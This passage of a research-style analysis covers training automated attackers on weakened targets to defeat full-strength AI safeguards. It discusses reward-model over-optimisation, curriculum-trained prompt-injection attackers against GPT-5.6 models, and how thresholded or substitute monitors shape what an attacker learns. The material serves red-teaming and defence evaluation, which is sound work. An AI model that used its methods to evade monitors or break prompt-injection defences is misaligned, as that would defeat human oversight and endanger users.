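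*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of α and β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

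### Finding the peak

Further reinforcement learning helps as long as the slope of the curve, α − β − β log *d*, is positive. The slope reaches zero at

*d* = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gold score is β*d*. As an illustration with made-up coefficients, let α be 0.6 and β be 0.2. The peak is then at *d* = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to about 55 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
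|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

At 16 nats, the model already has 87% of the largest possible gain, so stopping somewhat early gives up little of it. By 400 nats, almost all of the gain has disappeared. The small reward model's score would have kept rising roughly in line with *d*, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

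The peak is earlier and lower when the reward model is smaller. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. The peak's position depends exponentially on the ratio of α to β, so a modest change in β moves it a long way. In the example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 16 and lowers the gold score there from 1.48 to 1.01. Reducing β to 0.18 instead moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the score to 1.86.

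A reward model could also be too weak to be useful. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the small reward model cannot fully explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the gold score keeps rising as the model's score rises, by half as much on average.

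Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. This is similar to an attacker learning to exploit artefacts.

The small reward models learned from comparisons of the original language model's own answers, so their scores were informative about the answers it gave when optimisation began. Success against a weakened safeguard, however, may not predict success against the full-strength one, even early in training. An attacker that learned only strategy A from the earlier example would show no initial rise in success at full strength.

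Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. If attackers behaved similarly, a developer could use a small attacker to estimate how far to train a larger one, though two sizes are too few to rely on for this.

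Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point did not help either. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

Replacing the reward model with a newly trained one should do more. If a developer divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal parts and retrains the reward model for each part, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. In the example, one replacement halfway to *d* = 10 would add about 1.39 to the gold score, doubling it. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, but did not test it. According to a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

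### What later work found about over-optimisation

The pattern also appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d*, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-*n* sampling, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

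Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits useful optimisation. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* reaches about log *M*, moving further brings no benefit, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the useful distance.

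They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Over that range of data, the peak gold score followed the square root of log *M* closely, and much better than it followed *M* or √*M*. For the smallest reward model, log *M* itself fitted almost as well.

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they later fall, because it assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the data. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and a way of reweighting sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, so they did not test what happens when a model is trained against the reward model.

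None of this work involved an adversary. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warn that the curves may not hold for more capable systems. An attacker trains specifically to get past its target, so it might find flaws specific to the stand-in, and pass the peak, much sooner.

The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained on an easy model may have passed such a peak, since its few transferable attacks appeared midway through training. But unlike the gold score, an attacker's success rate against the real safeguard may stay at zero throughout training, and the developer then couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

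## What the cases share, and what they imply for monitors

The experiments used different targets, attackers and measures of success, so their success rates do not show which method is best. The table compares their designs. Its "direct run" column records whether the researchers also trained an attacker on the real safeguard alone, since without that baseline, readers cannot tell what the weakened version added.

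| Experiment | Weakened target | Use in training | Full-strength test | Direct run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Go | Earlier KataGo networks, then less search | Curriculum | KataGo with up to ten million visits | No | Won 95.7% at 4,096 visits, 72% at ten million |
| Tseng and colleagues, Go | KataGo with less search, sometimes older networks | Curriculum | KataGo with up to 65,536 visits | No | Three attackers won 27–56% at 65,536 visits; three faded above 512 |
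| Liu and colleagues, Auto-RT | Copy fine-tuned on harmful data | Its reward added to the original's | The original models | Yes | Average success rose from 21.8% to 29.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, Jailbreak-R1 | Three fine-tuned copies | Curriculum | Eight other models | Training reward only | 36.0–89.5%; the copies' contribution is unknown |
| Wen and colleagues, RL-Hammer | An undefended model | Joint training | GPT-4o, on simple tasks | Yes, almost no reward | 98% |
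| Yin and colleagues | Less robust models | Curriculum | GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes, 0% | 45.0% within ten attempts |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red | Older models and defenders still in training | Self-play | GPT-5.6, trained on GPT-Red's attacks | No | Under 4% of attempts |
| Springer and colleagues, images | Stand-ins with varying robustness | Attacks made on the stand-in | Other classifiers | No attacker trained | 43% with an ordinary stand-in, 73% with a slightly robust one, 57% with a more robust one |
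| Gao and colleagues, reward models | Smaller reward models | Optimisation against them | The gold reward model | No attacker trained | Gold score rose, then fell |

Only three of the seven experiments with a trained attacker include a direct run that shows what weakening added. The curriculum against GPT-5.6 is the strongest of the three because Yin and colleagues used PISmith, an algorithm designed for scarce rewards, in both the curriculum and the direct run, and the direct run still scored zero. In the RL-Hammer comparison, the direct run used plain GRPO, and PISmith later did better without an easier target. Researchers are more likely to publish a training method that worked, so weakened targets probably fail more often than the table suggests.

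### How large a gap an attacker can cross

Training usually worked better when the practice target was moderately weaker than the real safeguard than when it was much weaker. In Auto-RT, weakening the practice copy beyond a certain point did not improve attacks on the original. Training against GPT-5-nano prepared an attacker for GPT-5.6-Luna far better than training against the less robust GPT-4o-mini did. One Go attacker stalled when its opponent's search budget only doubled, from 4 visits to 8.

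However, some attackers crossed much larger gaps. The cyclic adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched about 76 times as deeply as in training. RL-Hammer paired an undefended 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o and defeated both. Small steps can also waste computation. The Go attacker that trained against a long series of KataGo networks did worse than one that skipped most of the series and used about a quarter as much computation.

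These exceptions make sense if the important gap is between the two targets' flaws rather than their strengths. Extra search makes KataGo much stronger but was slow to correct the network's misjudgement of rings, so an attack on that flaw kept working. GPT-4o-mini and Luna may have shared few flaws that the attacker could find. A developer therefore can't judge the gap from the models' general capability or names, which is why the pre-stage test is useful. Researchers usually apply the word "moderate" after they know which target worked.

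### When training has to include the real safeguard

Practice on easier targets was rarely enough to defeat a strong safeguard. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and Luna succeeded in 1.9% of single attempts against Terra on the GitHub tasks. After training on Terra itself, it succeeded in 29.2%.

Attackers sometimes defeated models they had never trained on, as the Terra attacker did with DeepSeek-v4-flash and Jailbreak-R1 did with several commercial models. But the Terra attacker had already learned to defeat a model that was harder for it than DeepSeek-v4-flash, and Jailbreak-R1's targets were older models with weaker defences. The Terra attacker succeeded in only 2.9% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Sol, which resisted it better than Terra did.

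Transfer without further training can therefore reveal a vulnerability, but it gives a poor estimate of the vulnerability's size. A developer who stopped after measuring the 1.9% rate against Terra would have underestimated the later rate on the same tasks by a factor of about 15.

### Variety and artefacts

The evidence that varied targets prevent mode collapse is weaker. Wallace and colleagues saw more varied attacks when they added defenders, but they judged the variety by reading GPT-Red's attacks rather than measuring it. RL-Hammer trained on two targets and still used the same strategy almost every time. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, every attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained captured rings of stones, and the differences between the attackers looked minor to human players.

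The number of targets probably matters less than whether a single attack can defeat them all. RL-Hammer's attacker found a strategy that worked on both of its targets, so it could earn reward without learning another. The Go defenders all descended from the same network and kept the same basic flaw, but OpenAI's defenders resisted different kinds of attack. If this explanation is right, two defenders that fail in different ways would help more than ten similar ones.

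Changing a target can also create artefacts, even when its weights stay the same, as the pass-adversary showed. Practising on artefacts does not always ruin an attacker, since the cyclic-adversary moved on from its first methods. Artefacts are most dangerous in the last stage before the real safeguard, because the attacker has no later stage in which to replace a useless strategy.

### Why two attackers give such different results for GPT-5.6

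GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, while the curriculum-trained attacker reached 93.8% on one GPT-5.6 model and 45.0% on another. These results come from different tests, so they do not contradict each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three GPT-5.6 models, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rate on each model for attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. The table compares these percentages with those for the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn.

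| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Curriculum attacker, per attempt | Curriculum attacker, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2.94 | 69.6 | 93.8 |
| Terra | 3.32 | 18.3 | 45.0 |
| Sol | 3.77 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

The choice of model can't explain the contradiction, because GPT-Red did about equally badly on all three. The number of attempts explains part of it. With ten independent attempts at each test case and a success rate of 3.32% per attempt, GPT-Red would succeed at least once in at most 29% of cases, which is much closer to the curriculum attacker's 45.0% on Terra. The true figure would probably be lower, because successes tend to cluster on a few vulnerable cases. On Sol, the curriculum attacker succeeded in 2.9% of attempts. If those successes had been evenly spread, it would have succeeded within ten attempts in 25% of cases, but the measured figure was 7.3%. For Luna, the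 same calculation gives GPT-Red at most 26%, far below 93.8%.

GPT-Red's rate may also measure something different from the curriculum attacker's. OpenAI defines it as successful attacks divided by total queries to the defender. GPT-Red can try out attacks before it submits one, and it is unclear from the definition whether these trials count as queries. If they do, an attacker that defeated the defender in every scenario but needed 30 queries each time would score only 3.3%. The curriculum attacker writes each attack without trials, so its rate does not have this ambiguity.

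The tasks also differ. OpenAI adapted scenarios from a prompt-injection contest, while Yin and colleagues used AgentDyn and had trained their attacker on its GitHub cases. Results for the same attacker and model can vary widely between tasks. On AgentDojo, which neither attacker is known to have trained on, the curriculum attacker succeeded against Terra in 57.1% of single attempts on Slack tasks but 3.4% on office tasks, and the latter figure is nearly equal to GPT-Red's average. The attackers' goals may also matter. In the one AgentDyn case that Yin and colleagues describe in detail, the goal was to make the agent post praise for a software project. GPT-Red's training goals included stealing private data and deleting directories, which are more suspicious.

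Training is probably the most important difference between the cases. GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had no chance to adapt afterwards. The curriculum attacker, by contrast, had trained on Luna and Terra, and neither model had trained on its attacks. The results on Sol and Terra support this explanation. Neither attacker had trained on Sol, and both succeeded in roughly 3% of attempts. On the GitHub tasks, the curriculum attacker succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra before it trained on that model. The similar rates could be partly a coincidence, since the tasks differed, but they suggest that GPT-Red might also do much better against GPT-5.6 after further training.

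Other differences matter little. OpenAI used roughly high reasoning effort and Yin and colleagues used a middle setting, but the curriculum attacker did almost as well against Terra at high effort. OpenAI tested the models without the protections used in its products, which should have made GPT-Red's task easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes new August versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, so each name covers two versions, but the update did not include Terra.

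The order of robustness among the three models depends on the attack. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through search and function calls, Terra resisted 94.6%, Sol 91.0% and Luna 89.7%. GPT-Red did slightly worse against Luna than against the other two, while Luna was by far the easiest target for the curriculum attacker. A developer who wants to arrange targets from weak to strong therefore needs to rank them using the attacker that will train on them.

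### What a failed attack can tell a developer

A low success rate is good evidence of a strong safeguard only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious flaw. If the attacker fails to find one, that chance falls to about 9% for an attacker that finds such flaws 90% of the time, but only to about 49% for one that finds them 5% of the time.

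Published tests have often used weak attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests used fixed collections of attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computation, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

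Low success rates for fixed attacks were poor evidence that a defence would withstand adapted ones. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add protective wording to the prompt, while adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. AutoInject, which also adapts to its target, did far worse against the larger Meta-SecAlign model, though it was tested on particularly hard cases. Estimates of a defence's strength can therefore differ widely between two adaptive attackers.

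Nasr and colleagues chose a method for each defence from reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient-based optimisation and human testers. They got these results without a weakened version, so practice on an easier target is only one way to obtain a strong attacker. In 2025, their automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios, while more than 500 human participants together found an attack in every scenario in that subset. GPT-Red has since outperformed human red-teamers on a different test, so people may no longer have this advantage.

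An attacker trained on a weakened version of a safeguard may also have learned only artefacts of that version. To check, the developer could test it on other safeguards of similar strength that have known flaws. AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards can contain a model that is working against its developers, also depend on strong attackers.

### Which weakened monitors keep failures nested

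None of the experiments in the table trained an attacker against a weakened monitor, so the following is extrapolated from the other cases. Suppose a monitor gives each attack a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.5. To make the attacker's training easier, the developer could raise the threshold to 0.8 or substitute a smaller monitor. The table shows made-up scores for five attacks and whether each would get through.

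| Attack | Real monitor's score | Smaller monitor's score | Real monitor, threshold 0.5 | Real monitor, threshold 0.8 | Smaller monitor, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Through | Through | Through |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Through | Through | Caught |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Caught | Through | Through |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Caught | Through | Caught |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Caught | Caught | Through |

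Any attack that gets past the real monitor also gets past the same monitor with a higher threshold. Attacks 1 and 2 defeat the real monitor, and raising the threshold to 0.8 lets through both of them and two others. The smaller monitor is also weaker overall, since it misses three attacks and the real one misses two. But it catches attack 2, so an attacker that trains on it will learn to avoid an attack that works on the real monitor. The attacker is also rewarded for attack 5, which gets past the smaller monitor even though the real one gives it a high suspicion score.

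Retraining the monitor to make it less accurate has the same problem, because retraining can raise some scores and lower others. RL-Hammer's results on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 included reversals of this kind. The developer could restore nesting by making the smaller monitor more lenient, and in this example a threshold of 0.7 is enough. But in practice, the developer would need to know the smaller monitor's score for every attack that defeats the real one, and during a cold start there are no such attacks to check.

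If an attack has to pass every monitor separately, any attack that beats the full safeguard also beats a version with one monitor removed. But if the system combines the monitors' scores, removing one can make the safeguard stricter for some attacks. Suppose two monitors give an attack scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the system raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. The average is 0.4, so the attack gets through. If the developer removes the first monitor, the average rises to 0.6 and the same attack sets off the alarm.

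If the monitor is a language model, it may give the same attack a different score each time. Raising the threshold still can't make an attack less likely to pass, because any score below 0.5 is also below 0.8. The same is true of tasks with many steps if the monitor's only effect is to stop the attempt, because an attempt that stays below 0.5 throughout would run the same way with a threshold of 0.8.

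### Why nesting does not decide what the attacker learns

Even with perfect nesting, training can favour the wrong approach, as in the example of strategies A and B. Suppose the scores from an attacker's usual approach are normally distributed with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The approach gets past a threshold of 0.8 in about 69% of attempts, but the real threshold of 0.5 in only about 0.6%. About 5% of groups of eight attempts would be informative at the real threshold.

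In the favourable case, the attacker can gradually make this approach less suspicious. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.7, where about 31% of attempts succeed and about 95% of groups are informative. If training brings the average score down to 0.65, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.6, and the success rate again starts at about 31%. One more step of the same size reaches the real threshold without a cold start.

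In the unfavourable case, the attacker cannot get the usual approach to score below 0.6. A different approach scores 0.4 in one attempt out of ten and 0.9 in the others, so it succeeds 10% of the time at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.8, the usual approach earns almost seven times as much reward, so the attacker may abandon the only approach that works at the real threshold before the training threshold drops far enough to make it worthwhile. Failures are perfectly nested in both cases. The cases differ in whether attacks that come close to the real threshold can be improved until they pass it.

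A raised threshold at least lets the developer detect this problem early. The developer can record the highest score in each attempt and check whether it would have set off an alarm at 0.5. This gives the attacker's success rate against the real monitor throughout training, without running the monitor again. The same method works for a removed filter if it keeps running in the background without blocking anything. With a substitute or retrained monitor, the developer has to run the real monitor as well. If successes at the real threshold become rarer while the training reward rises, the attacker is learning the wrong approach, and the developer can lower the threshold sooner or return to an earlier snapshot.

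### When an alarm ends the attempt

An attacker can usually try again after a chat model refuses, so many experiments count the best of several attempts. But an alarm may end the attempt and lead a person to investigate. OpenAI describes classifiers for Sol and Terra that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, and separate systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. With safeguards like these, a failed attempt can make the next one harder.

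Success within ten attempts can then be misleading. If each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *s* and sets off an alarm with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before the first alarm, with no limit on attempts, is

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

With *s* at 2%, an attacker that faces no alarms succeeds within ten independent attempts about 18% of the time. This falls to 2% if every failure sets off an alarm that ends the attack, but only to about 17% if 10% of attempts set off an alarm and the rest fail unnoticed. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the attacker fails unnoticed as well as how often it succeeds.

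The chance of an alarm also grows with the number of actions in a task. If each action has a 95% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, an attack of 20 actions escapes notice about 36% of the time. If each action has a 99% chance, the attack escapes notice about 82% of the time. A small change to the threshold can therefore greatly change how often whole attacks succeed, so the developer may need smaller steps between thresholds for long tasks than for short ones.

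Penalising an alarm more than an ordinary failure, because its consequences are serious, could teach the attacker to do nothing during a cold start. Suppose that an alarm earns −1, a quiet failure earns 0 and no attempt succeeds. The penalty makes the rewards in a group differ, so GRPO reinforces avoiding the alarm, and the easiest way to avoid it is to abandon the attack. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with the side conditions in Auto-RT. A developer could wait until the attacker has started to succeed before introducing the penalty.

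A weaker monitor also can't help an attacker that is unable to complete the hostile task. The developer can check for this first by switching the monitor off. If the attacker still fails, it needs easier tasks or more skill.

One clear advantage of training against monitors is that their suspicion scores give the attacker feedback even when every attempt fails. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search these scores when they attacked four prompt-injection detectors. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. They also found that combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, although detectors still blocked less sophisticated ones. Because the search had the scores in all four cases, these results do not show how much the scores contributed.

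Rewarding low scores can still favour an approach that never gets below the threshold, so the developer would need to keep checking whether attacks succeed against the full-strength safeguard. An actual adversary may also be unable to see the scores, in which case a search that relies on them for each new attack would lose its feedback. A trained attacker needs the scores only during training and can be tested without them.
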